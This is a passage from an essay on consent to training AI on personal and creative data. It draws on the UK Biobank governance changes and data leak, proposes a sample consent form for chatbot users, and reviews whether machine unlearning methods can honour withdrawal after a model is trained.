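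The review had also become less independent. At first, an outside Ethics and Governance Council monitored whether research fitted UK Biobank's purpose and the public interest. UK Biobank later replaced it with an ethics committee of its own board, and people involved in the project have described its review of applications as "relatively permissive". Critics had called the council "toothless", so the practical loss may be small. But if volunteers consented to the governance, removing its independent part was a good reason to ask for their consent again.

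Barn anticipates the reply that consent isn't UK Biobank's legal ground for processing the data. That may settle the legal question, but UK Biobank appealed to the volunteers' consent when people complained about the insurers. It can't fairly rely on that consent in one dispute and treat it as unnecessary in the next.

### Half a million records for sale

Volunteers also expected UK Biobank to keep control of the data after approving a project. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned by email that someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings. According to DW, a British minister told Parliament that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The records contained no names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

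In two of the three cases, the hospitals blamed someone outside the approved project who had used a colleague's account to get in. UK Biobank couldn't verify these explanations. Since 2024 it had required nearly all new projects to work on its own online platform, which blocked downloads of the original data files. Researchers could still download their results, and the platform didn't check results files for participants' records. UK Biobank thinks the sellers altered the data and downloaded it in results files.

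Copies downloaded before the 2024 change are even harder to control. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data under contracts that required them to delete it when their projects ended. About 700 have never confirmed that they deleted it.

After data on 500,000 UK Biobank participants was listed for sale in China, UK Biobank's chief scientist at first told the BBC that "ultimately it's the fault of these rogue researchers", as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Biobank Data of 500K Listed for Sale in China*. Six weeks later, an inquiry admitted that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data and that its monitoring had missed every listing. The admission is more credible because board members sat on the inquiry. They also warned that an AI model trained on participants' records might reproduce those records when prompted.

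Asking for specific consent would not have stopped a postgraduate with a borrowed login. The failure is still worse for broad consent, because volunteers who don't know which studies will use their data can rely only on the safeguards. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude that oversight has to continue after a biobank grants access. UK Biobank estimates that checking every download by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system, due in early 2027. UK Biobank closed the platform in April. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform had passed an independent security check and was awaiting official approval to reopen in stages.

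Very few volunteers left. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals by 22 May, or about one in 2,700 of the people it could contact, and another 109 requests were undecided. Earlier reports about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals. These figures are better evidence of acceptance than a chatbot user leaving a setting unchanged, since UK Biobank had written to the volunteers about the leak and they could leave without losing anything. But some may have stayed without accepting what happened, because leaving wouldn't have retrieved any copies of the data, and someone who is angry about insurers may still want to help cancer research.

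### Asking more often

Dynamic consent would give such a volunteer more choices than staying or leaving. While UK Biobank was still consulting on its plans, some members of the public asked to be able to opt out of individual studies. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011, and its participants can change particular choices online. CHRIS is far smaller than UK Biobank, but it shows that dynamic consent can work in a long-running study of thousands of people.

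There is also evidence that people want biobanks to ask for permission. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman et al., 2010) studied an American research project on ageing that went back to its participants for permission to put their genetic data in a federal database. About 86% said yes. When the researchers later interviewed 365 people who had agreed, 90% said it was important that they had been asked, and 67% would have found it unacceptable to be told without being asked. A biobank that doesn't ask because most people would agree therefore neglects something those people care about. However, these were loyal participants answering a single request, and they might have lost patience with a hundred.

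Consent fatigue is a reasonable prediction with little data to support it. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that it would occur but give no figures, and a platform could avoid sending many requests by letting people choose broad consent for most research. The difficulty of reaching participants is better documented. UK Biobank had no valid email address for about 112,000 of the 425,000 participants it could contact, so an online system would have missed more than a quarter of them. The people missed would probably be older and less comfortable online, which matters in a study of ageing and disease. Most biobanks have kept some version of broad consent.

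A biobank could keep broad consent for ordinary medical research and ask again about the few uses it knows are divisive. UK Biobank knew before recruitment that insurance research was divisive. It could have put one question about insurers on the form, and it would have learned far more about what volunteers accept from the answers than it did from 31 withdrawals.

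## What would meaningful consent to AI training contain?

There is a serious case that nobody can meaningfully consent to AI training, because broad consent depends on a defined range of uses and a general-purpose model hardly has one. UK Biobank's volunteers at least knew that researchers would study health, but a chatbot user who agrees to training helps build a model that strangers will use for homework, advertising copy, medical questions and perhaps fraud.

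### The consent gap

Pistilli and Trevelin accept that people can consent to the first use of their data, but argue that people can't meaningfully consent to everything a model might later produce from it. They call this difference the "consent gap" and attribute it to three problems.

Consent to AI training has a scope problem because nobody can foresee a model's outputs. Developers often can't explain a model's answers, so they can't tell an illustrator how her technique will turn up in other people's pictures. Few people could follow a technical explanation anyway, and the possible outputs are practically unlimited. Pistilli and Trevelin therefore doubt that consent to training a generative model can be specific, informed and unambiguous, as European law requires. Companies can also infer things people never disclosed. Target, an American retailer, predicted which customers were pregnant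 from purchases such as vitamins and cotton balls, and reportedly sent baby advertisements to a teenager whose father did not yet know.

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consenting to training can create an "autonomy trap", leaving people with less control over their lives later, even though consent is usually defended as a way to protect that control. A system built on people's data may shape how others see them. It may also predict their behaviour and close off options, as when a lender's algorithm puts a borrower in a high-risk group. Someone may even use it to imitate a person's voice, face or writing in ways the person would hate.

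The temporality problem is that people can't easily take their data back out of a model that has already learned from it.

Some of these examples don't fully support the argument. Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes how Clearview AI built a facial recognition database for police from more than 20 billion images without asking anyone's permission. Target's shoppers hadn't agreed to pregnancy predictions either, so neither example shows that asking for consent would have failed. The voice actor who permits the use of their voice in audiobooks and later hears it endorse a politician is a better example, because the actor did give consent.

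### Consent never covers everything

The scope problem is older than AI. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people who consent to an act under one description don't thereby consent to everything that description implies or the act causes. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right, even though organs consist of tissue. A more detailed form would not have solved the general problem, because an operation can always be described more fully, and O'Neill concludes that wholly specific consent is an illusion.

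Consent can't require people to foresee everything, because then nobody could consent to surgery. O'Neill gives consent the more modest purpose of providing reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. That takes a limited amount of accurate and relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to change one's mind. A patient who decides after reading only the first leaflet has judged that it was enough.

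Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a waiver of particular expectations that leaves the others in place. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the expectation that nobody will cut them open, but can still expect the surgeon not to sell photographs of it. Pistilli and Trevelin suggest that this approach could suit AI. On this view, a chatbot user must know which ordinary expectations the company wants them to give up and be able to rely on the rest, but doesn't have to imagine every sentence a future model might write.

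Companies can't use this argument to defend vague terms. If consenting to something doesn't mean consenting to its consequences, a user who agrees to "improve the model" without knowing that models can memorise passages hasn't accepted that risk. A company that wants consent to cover a known risk has to tell users about it. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, concludes more generally that "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent".

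The waiver theory also has a weakness here. Patients and surgeons share a rough idea of what is normal in a hospital, but people have had only a few years to form expectations about chatbots, and some have hardly any. *Consent as a compositional act*, which discusses keeping and using research data, suggests working out what people legitimately expect and then saying where the project might depart from it. An AI company that did this would have to write down what it promises people as well as what it asks of them.

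### How much of the gap remains

Enforceable promises address much of the scope problem. If an audiobook company keeps its voice model on its own servers and blocks political scripts, the actor can consent without foreseeing every sentence the model will speak. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer keep any promise about how the voice is used, and the actor has effectively given blanket consent. Permission to "develop our products", with no further limits, has the same defect.

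The autonomy trap is a weaker objection. Many valid choices, such as marrying or taking out a mortgage, leave people with fewer options later. Much of the harm also doesn't depend on whether the person consented. A lender's algorithm will score a borrower whose records were never in its training data, so refusing would not have helped, and the remedy is to regulate lenders. Imitation is the exception, because the actor's own recordings make it possible, so a request for consent has to address it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists reasons for requiring consent that don't depend on autonomy, such as protecting people, preventing abuse and preserving trust.

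The temporality problem remains almost entirely unresolved. O'Neill wants people to be able to withdraw consent, but she accepts that a surgeon can't undo the removal of an appendix. Irreversible consent can be valid if the person knows beforehand that it is irreversible, so a company must at least tell users this before they decide.

### What creative workers want to know

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 writers, programmers, artists and designers. Almost all of them wanted companies to ask before training on their work. They wanted to know whether and how a company would use their work for training, and how long it would keep it, including after they had left the job. They also wanted plain language and enough time to react. People can understand this information without studying neural networks.

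The interviewees were under 29 on average, and the researchers found them through personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Fiverr, so their answers don't represent creative workers in general. Still, the answers fit O'Neill's modest account of consent better than the idea that people need full information to consent.

Several interviewees accepted training on work they did for an employer but not on their personal projects. One designer didn't much care about the use of work designs but would have been "mad" about the use of personal ones. A single switch doesn't let the chatbot user similarly allow training on spreadsheet questions but refuse it on conversations about the sister.

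People's answers also depended on how good AI was at the time. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but expected to become much more reluctant if they ever threatened the engineer's job prospects. Coding models have improved greatly since the paper appeared in April 2025, so that engineer might already answer differently. Asking for consent only once, at the start, would not capture this change of mind.

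### A standard for AI training

A company should say what kind of model it will train and which uses it rules out. It should also name any permitted uses it knows many people would object to, such as policing and defence, just as UK Biobank should have named insurers. One interviewee would have been furious if a far-right group had made images with a model trained on the interviewee's work, a possibility that the words "improve our services" would not bring to mind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks whether people who consented to one research project have also consented to the use of their data in a general scientific model. By O'Neill's reasoning they haven't, unless someone told them about the general model.

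Contributors also need to know who will hold the model, which even careful projects can leave open. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, describe 15 British choirs that helped make a dataset for *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The project had a data steward and took legal advice, and the choirs consented to training. But they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition. A request for consent should therefore cover the weights as well as the data, including what happens to both if someone buys the company.

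Consent should cover later models too. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that a developer can train a new model on an old one's outputs, and then no longer needs the original work. A promise that applied only to the first model would then give very little protection.

A consent request should plainly state the foreseeable harms, including that the model may memorise a passage and repeat it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on private messages to an imperfectly packed bundle of those messages that strangers can query.

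Meaningful consent would also cover imitation. Copyright usually doesn't protect a style, as Hutiri and colleagues note in discussing the early 2025 craze for pictures resembling Studio Ghibli's films. An artist who cares whether a model imitates their style therefore needs a promise from the developer. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin are unsure how much protection this gives.

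The third is competition. A company can tell translators that its model may do the work they sell, even though it can't forecast their income.

People should be able to refuse training and still use the service. Knodel and colleagues recommend that messaging companies ask separately about using the service, using an AI feature within it, and training on that use. They report that European regulators don't regard consent as freely given if refusing means losing the service, or if the company bundles consent with its general terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a useful rule in India that voids any part of a consent that goes beyond what the stated purpose needs.

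Refusal is harder to protect at work. One engineer told Kyi and colleagues that the employer owned everything, so "they could do whatever they want with our code". The researchers recommend protecting workers from any direct or indirect penalty for saying no. That would be hard to enforce when an employer can choose not to renew a contract.

For oversight, O'Neill suggests asking for consent in two stages. The public would first approve a system for collecting and using data, and individuals would then give a limited consent within it. Iceland did this for its deCODE genetic database, though critics objected to how it conducted the public stage. O'Neill also wants individuals to have a simple way to check that an institution does what it promised. A chatbot company could show each user which models it had trained on their chats. But it couldn't do so if it had cut every link between chats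 and accounts to protect privacy. A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes and give the key to a separate team.

Companies need to tell contributors about new uses of their work before those uses begin. Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology advances, and Knodel and colleagues also recommend renewing consent periodically. Companies should also ask again if they are sold or decide to publish a model's weights.

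Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, as Indian law already requires. According to Knodel and colleagues, when Meta began training on Brazilians' posts, people had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

| Condition | Clickwrap | Specific consent | Broad consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Often as vague as "improve our services" | One described study | A defined range, such as health research |
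| Who may hold the data and the model | The company, and often whoever buys it | A named research team | Approved researchers; forms may not mention models |
| Foreseeable harms | Scattered through long terms, if present | The risks of that study | The risks of storing and sharing data |
| Refusal without losing the service | Uncommon, though ChatGPT and Claude allow it | Required | Required |
| Oversight | Regulators and courts, usually afterwards | An ethics board, beforehand | Ethics review and an access committee |
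| Notice of new uses | The company revises its terms | A new request every time | A new request only outside the agreed range |
| Exit | Usually affects future training only | The person can stop at any time | The person can withdraw, but not from finished studies |

Specific consent, which looks best in the table, doesn't suit a general-purpose model because there is no single study to describe, and people would soon tire of requests for every training run and product. Manson and O'Neill also deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. Broad consent is a more practical starting point, provided that the developer also tells people who holds the model and what it might repeat, imitate or replace, which biobanks had less reason to include.

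### A one-page form for the chatbot user

A chatbot company could put the request on one screen. The two-year limit and the yearly renewal below are only examples.

> May we train AI models on your chats?
>
> 1. The assistant works the same whether you say yes or no.
> 2. If you say yes, we will train our general-purpose assistants on your new chats. We won't use your chats for advertising or to build a profile of you, and we won't train a model to imitate you.
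> 3. Many people and organisations use our models. Some work in policing and defence.
> 4. We will keep training copies of your chats for up to two years. We won't sell or publish them, or publish the models we train on them. Before anyone buys our company, we will delete the copies unless you agree otherwise.
> 5. We remove names and contact details first, but we will miss some. A model may memorise something you wrote and repeat it to a stranger. Our models may also learn to do work you do for a living.
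> 6. Your yes covers only you. We try to leave out what you write about other people, and pictures that show them.
> 7. An outside committee, which we don't appoint, checks what we train on. It can stop us, and it publishes its decisions.
> 8. We will ask you again before we do anything else with your chats, and at least once a year. If you don't answer, we will stop.
> 9. You can change your answer here at any time. We will then delete the training copies, but we can't remove what finished models have already learned.
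>
> Yes, train on my chats / No, don't train on my chats
>
> Tap any line to read more, or see which models have trained on your chats.

The form takes a little over a minute to read at ordinary speed. Many people will still skip to the two equal buttons. But the buttons state what people would be permitting and how to refuse, so even a hurried user comes close to meeting Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement. Those who want more detail can tap for it, as O'Neill recommends.

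The request for consent has to be separate from the terms of service. India's rules already require a privacy notice that people can understand on its own, in English or one of the languages listed in the country's constitution. A company shouldn't ask for consent when someone has just typed that they want to die, and it shouldn't accept a child's answer.

A company can use this form honestly only if the promises are true. Point 7 requires a committee with real power. Point 4 requires deletion before a sale, because Character.AI also had a reassuring privacy policy and still put its users' chats up for sale in its 2026 bankruptcy. Point 5 will lead some people to refuse. If the company left it out for that reason, it would be getting consent by hiding a known risk, which is the deception that O'Neill thinks consent exists to prevent.

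### The novelist and the forum poster

The developer can't reach the novelist through a consent screen, so it has to go through an agent or publisher. If the request stops at the publisher, the developer can get at most a licence, not the novelist's consent. Silence can't count as a yes, because the novelist may never have seen the request. The novelist wouldn't lose a service by refusing, but a publisher could make its next contract depend on agreement, which would put the novelist in much the same position as the engineer.

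A consent form for a novelist would focus less on privacy and more on the book. The developer should test its models for memorised passages, report the results, and say whether it will let users ask for imitations and what it will pay.

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI object that opting in to training is all or nothing, because the creator must either accept every future use or miss the beneficial ones. They would also give creators control at two later points, when a user asks a model for something and when someone distributes the result. Software would compare each request with conditions the creator had set, and would refuse it unless the creator had opted in. The novelist could then allow summaries for students but forbid new chapters.

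Sony owns a large music catalogue and would probably benefit from such a system. The system is still a good answer to much of the scope problem, because the creator's conditions apply to an actual request. It is weaker when a user describes the novelist's style without naming the novelist. The check also depends on the developer's honesty, so the novelist would still need the right to refuse training.

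Only the platform can contact the forum poster, perhaps through a ten-year-old email address. It would have to ask for consent before licensing the archive, then leave out the posts of anyone who refused, including passages quoted by others. The poster's consent form should mention the health details in old threads and the chance that riders will stop visiting the forum and ask a chatbot instead, but imitation of the poster's style hardly matters here.

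A public announcement of the deal would not be enough for consent, because it would inform posters without letting them refuse. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", people who would withdraw their data from training if they had the information and the opportunity. One of them, a blogger called Maddie, knew that AI companies were probably training on her research posts but had no say in the matter.

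Some posters will have died or abandoned their accounts, so a developer cannot get their consent. It would have to justify training on their posts in some other way, such as by the benefit to everyone else.

### When one person's yes cannot cover everyone

The chatbot user can't consent for the sister. O'Neill notes that patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives without asking them, and that medicine would be impractical if they had to ask. The user may discuss the sister with a chatbot for a similar reason, to get help. But the user gets the same help whether or not the company later trains on the conversation, so this reason doesn't justify training on it without the sister's consent.

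One solution is to give everyone concerned a veto. O'Neill considers this for genetic tests, which can reveal as much about relatives as about the patient. A young person who tests positive for Huntington's disease may learn that a parent with no symptoms will develop it. O'Neill rejects a family veto because it would obstruct people who need to know their own genetic status. In AI training, a veto would do far less harm. If a developer leaves out one wedding photograph, the person who uploaded it loses nothing and the developer loses almost nothing, so a veto is reasonable here even though it would be unreasonable in a clinic.

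A company that trains AI on a user's photographs usually can't ask the other people in them for consent, because it doesn't know who they are. It should leave out photographs in which anyone except the user is recognisable, or blur the other faces first.

Individual consent is harder to apply to group chats. A company could train only on messages from members who had agreed, but one of those messages might say "so sorry about the miscarriage" and reveal the news of a member who refused. It is safer to leave out the whole conversation unless everyone in it has agreed. Knodel and colleagues go further for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and intended recipients can read. They argue that training a shared model on such messages is incompatible with the encryption's guarantee of confidentiality.

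Creative work also often has several contributors. Hutiri and colleagues give the example of a song with several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a sampled musician. Giving each of them a veto could do more harm than it would with a wedding photograph, because one refusal could deny the others a licence fee they want. Contracts often settle who can license the recording, but one singer's voice may be recognisable in what the model produces. It seems fair to let the rights holder decide whether the song can be used for training, and each singer decide whether the model can imitate their voice.

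*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies to decide whether companies may train on uploaded images, partly because one person's pictures often involve other people. An assembly could set a sensible rule for wedding photographs, but it couldn't know that a particular guest is hiding from a violent former partner. That guest would still need a way to make the company leave the picture out.

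## Can consent be withdrawn after a model has been trained?

A company can easily leave out a wedding photograph if a guest in it objects before training starts. A guest who objects afterwards might want the company to stop collecting such pictures, delete its stored copies, leave them out of the next model, or remove their influence from the present one. Removing their influence is by far the hardest, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers it to users.

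### What a user can take back in 2026

| What the user wants | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No further collection | No; saved chats stay until the user deletes them | No, but chats last only 30 days if training is off |
| Deletion of stored copies | Yes, except chats already separated from the account or needed for security or legal reasons | Deleted chats stay out of future training |
| Exclusion from the next model | New chats only | New chats and stored older ones |
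| Removal from the present model | No | No |

Suppose the chatbot user regrets telling Claude about the sister. Deleting the conversation keeps it out of future training, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says it stays in a training run that has already begun. On ChatGPT, the user could have opened a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on and keeps for up to 30 days.

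Other companies set similar limits. LinkedIn told its members that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place" (Fortune, 2024). Google (2025) warned Gemini users that deleting their activity didn't delete chats that human reviewers had read, which it kept for up to three years. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that people may object or ask for deletion, but that these rights are "limited" and that acting on them in a training dataset is complex.

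### Training again from the start

The surest way to remove someone's material is to delete it from the corpus and retrain the model from random weights. Developers can't subtract one document from a trained model, because each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones. A post about carburettors used early in training slightly alters everything the model learns afterwards. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) therefore counts an unlearning method as successful if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the document would.

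Retraining is expensive even for small models. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used 512 specialised chips for three days to train a model with 7 billion weights. Nobody could repeat that for every request to remove data. In 2024 the French data protection regulator suggested that developers collect requests and retrain periodically where the cost isn't disproportionate. Ideally, it said, they would do this within the GDPR's time limit for answering requests, which is one month, or up to three in difficult cases. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, especially for open models with no business behind them.

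Developers already do something similar, though more slowly, by regularly replacing old models with new ones. If a company leaves a user's chats out of the next model's training data and then retires the current model, the chats are eventually fully removed. This works only if the company doesn't build the new model from the old one's weights or train it on the old one's answers.

A developer that prepares in advance can avoid some of the retraining. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued the training of existing models while recording the order of the documents, the random choices and the settings at every step. To delete a document, the system goes back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that document, then repeats the rest of the training with a blank in the document's place. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to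 that of a separate run without the deleted data.

The amount of training saved depends on where the documents fall in the training order. If the forum poster wrote 99 posts and they are scattered at random, the earliest will on average appear 1% of the way in, and the developer would have to replay the other 99%.

### Splitting the corpus into parts

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded training, in which the developer divides the corpus into S parts and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Each document belongs to only one part, so a single deletion request requires retraining only one of the S models.

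This advantage disappears quickly as requests arrive. If requests fall on the parts at random, one request misses a given part with probability 1 − 1/S, and k requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of parts to retrain is therefore:

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 parts, one request affects 1 part, ten requests affect about 8, and a hundred affect about 19.9. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappeared once requests exceeded about three times the number of parts. They cite evidence that people ask for the deletion of roughly one item in a million. In a corpus of a billion documents, that would be a thousand requests, enough to affect all 20 parts.

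Sharding can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, but by about 19 points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where retraining was only 1.36 times as fast. Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy in a similar task by starting every part from a shared model trained on public data. But in a language model, the novelist's book and the forum poster's answers would probably be in that shared model, where sharding doesn't help remove them. A company could more usefully shard its users' chats, since it has promised those users that they can withdraw.

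### Editing the finished model

Most recent research is on editing a model without retraining it. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted material, which makes the model less likely to reproduce its words, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's general ability.

It is hard to tell whether such editing has removed anything. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that many tests check only whether the model still gives the old answer. A model that refused every question about the novelist's book would score very well on such a test. But a model retrained without the book might still answer some of the questions, because its training data could include reviews of the book. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model.

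In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to restore material that had been removed from a model. One removal method had lowered the model's accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A brief round of further training raised it back to about 77%. This training used the removed material itself, and a model that had never seen the material would also have learned something from it, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Training on other data also restored the material, though more slowly, which is better evidence that something had remained. However, they found one case in which the forgetting seemed permanent and did little other damage.

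Removed material can even return by accident. Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding can cancel the small changes from editing. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods and found that compression to 4 bits brought back forgotten content, but compression to 8 bits did not. Newer methods may have largely fixed this. The method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery of forgotten content at either level. The one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) remained effective on books, but on news articles its score for remembered facts rose from about 19 to 29 after compression.

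A user would also want some proof that the company had done what it promised. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P. (2026) judged eleven deletion methods by whether the model forgot the material, whether it kept its other abilities, whether the deletion was hidden from outsiders, and whether the company had evidence that it had happened. No method met all four criteria, and ten damaged the model's other abilities too much. Evidence and secrecy are hard to combine because the mark that lets a company confirm a deletion may also let an outsider work out that someone asked for one.

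Tiwary and colleagues' own remedy improves the scores, but it requires the company to keep running the model that learned from the user's data. That original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts to which the edited model assigns a much lower probability.

### Hiding without removing

Their remedy is closer to an output filter, which stops a system from showing certain material but doesn't change the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that people who confuse suppressing material with removing it will misjudge what a company has done to comply with the law.

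OpenAI offers suppression to anyone, with or without an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask the company to stop ChatGPT from giving out personal information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. They must prove their identity, give reasons and send links to chats in which the information appeared. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse the request.

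Filtering a model's output is much quicker than retraining it, and may be enough for someone whose old address keeps appearing in answers. It does less for a chatbot user whose conversations were used for training, because they can't point the developer to a passage that the model has so far repeated only to strangers. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

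### A part that can be detached

FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is designed so that data owners can withdraw their data after training. It starts with a model trained on public web text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes everything already in it and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own data. The owner shares the module but not the data. A component called a router selects which modules process each token. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router, without retraining the model.

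Shi and colleagues built a version with the public module and seven others, covering news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the average scores in their full test, 52.4 against 42.4, imply about 24%. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

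The design sacrifices some quality. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. A module can also leak its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and recovered 0.7% of them almost word for word, against 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. They recommend extra privacy protection for owners with sensitive data.

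FlexOlmo lets the owner of a dataset withdraw it, but the owner is often not the person who wrote the material. A forum platform could withdraw its module when a licence expired. If a single forum poster wanted their posts removed, the developer would have to retrain the platform's module without them. That would still take much less training than redoing the public model, because Shi and colleagues trained each module on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion. But nobody can detach the public model, and if the operator publishes the weights, people who have downloaded them can keep every module.

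### Is a finished model like a finished study?

UK Biobank doesn't remove a volunteer's data from finished studies after the volunteer withdraws, and few people think this makes the volunteer's consent worthless. AI developers could reasonably argue that they shouldn't be held to a higher standard for models they have already trained.

A finished model stays in use after a person withdraws consent. It keeps answering questions and earning money for its developer, and it may repeat a passage from that person's data years later. A published study usually contains averages, so readers can't extract a volunteer's blood results from it. Pistilli and Trevelin add that developers go on modifying a model, and that its outputs spread and become training material for others. They call the growing gap between the original permission and these later uses "consent decay".

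A developer could come closer to the biobank's position by promising to retire every model trained on a person's chats within a fixed time after that person withdraws. Businesses that rely on an old model would dislike this, and it wouldn't work for published weights. But for a chatbot the company runs itself, it would make a permanent consequence temporary.

### Consent that nobody can take back

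A person can validly consent to something irreversible if they know beforehand that it can't be undone. This applies to a patient who agrees to have an appendix removed, a kidney donor, and an author who publishes a book. The author can later refuse a new edition but can't recall the copies readers already own.

People cannot sign away everything. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would destroy the freedom that gives their choices authority. Letting a company train on one's chats gives up far less, so permanent consent can be valid if the company says plainly that it cannot be withdrawn.

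But the comparison with donation is too generous to developers in one respect. Surgeons didn't choose to make kidney removal irreversible, whereas developers partly choose how hard withdrawal will be when they decide, before training, whether to keep records, divide the corpus or put users' chats in a separate module. When a company says it can't remove someone's data, this may be true only because of how it built the model. The company should at least have taken the affordable steps before asking people to accept the result. Retraining a large model every month isn't affordable, but keeping chats in a replaceable module might be.

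A warning also works less well for chats than for a book. The novelist knew what the book contained before publishing it, but a chatbot user agrees before most of the conversations have taken place, and may not know which of them matter until a custody dispute three years later. European law lets people withdraw consent at any time, so a company that relies on consent there can't replace that right with a warning. Pistilli and Trevelin think AI developers very likely fail to respect the right in practice.

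The one-page form for chatbot users mentions the limit in its last line, after most hurried readers will have stopped. It should put the limit directly above the buttons, and the company should delay training so that people have time to reconsider. The line could read as follows, with periods that are only examples:

> We wait 30 days before training on a chat. Until then, you can take it back completely. After that, you can keep it out of new models, but we can't remove it from models already trained on it. If you withdraw, we will retire those models within three years.

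Neither the novelist nor the forum poster saw any such warning, so a developer can't say that they accepted the risk. They never made an agreement, so they aren't breaking one if they object after training. If the developer should have asked them first, the high cost of removal is a poor reply to their objection, since asking before training would have avoided that cost.

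## Does it matter to a model's knowledge how the data was obtained?

People will rely for some time on models that learned from the novelist's book and the forum poster's answers without permission. Someone who objects may mean that the models' answers are unreliable, or that nobody has the right to use them. A lack of consent could make it wrong to use an answer, but it has almost no bearing on whether the answer is true.

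### True answers from a bad source

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists believe in the ring because experiments support it, and the dream is no reason to doubt it. Likewise, if a model gives the right spark plug gap for a 1974 Honda, the answer is right even though the developer scraped it from the poster's forum. If the poster had the gap wrong, a consent form would not have corrected it. (A model's values are a different matter, since no experiment can settle them.)

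Asking for consent could even make a model less reliable. If careful newspapers refused and websites full of junk articles agreed, a developer that respected their answers would train on a higher proportion of junk.

The origin of a claim can still be evidence about its quality. In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp held prisoners in tanks of icy water to learn how German airmen might survive a fall into the sea. Some 80 to 90 prisoners died. In *Nazi Science* (1990), the surgeon Robert Berger re-examined the experiments and found the surviving reports incomplete and inconsistent. The doctor in charge, Sigmund Rascher, also had a history of fraud. Berger concluded that the results could neither advance science nor save lives. But the results are unreliable because Rascher's work was careless and dishonest. An honest experimenter could have taken accurate measurements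 from the same prisoners in an equally evil experiment.

Secrecy about sources is an exception, because it stops people from checking them. A doctor who can't find out whether a model learned about a drug from clinical trials or from advertisements has less reason to trust its answer. Garcia and Reiss describe a similar problem in *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (2026). Sound professionals said they couldn't tell what commercial models had learned from, and some doubted that a general model could reproduce the sound of a Ugandan market. With a list of the training recordings, a designer could at least see whether any came from Uganda.

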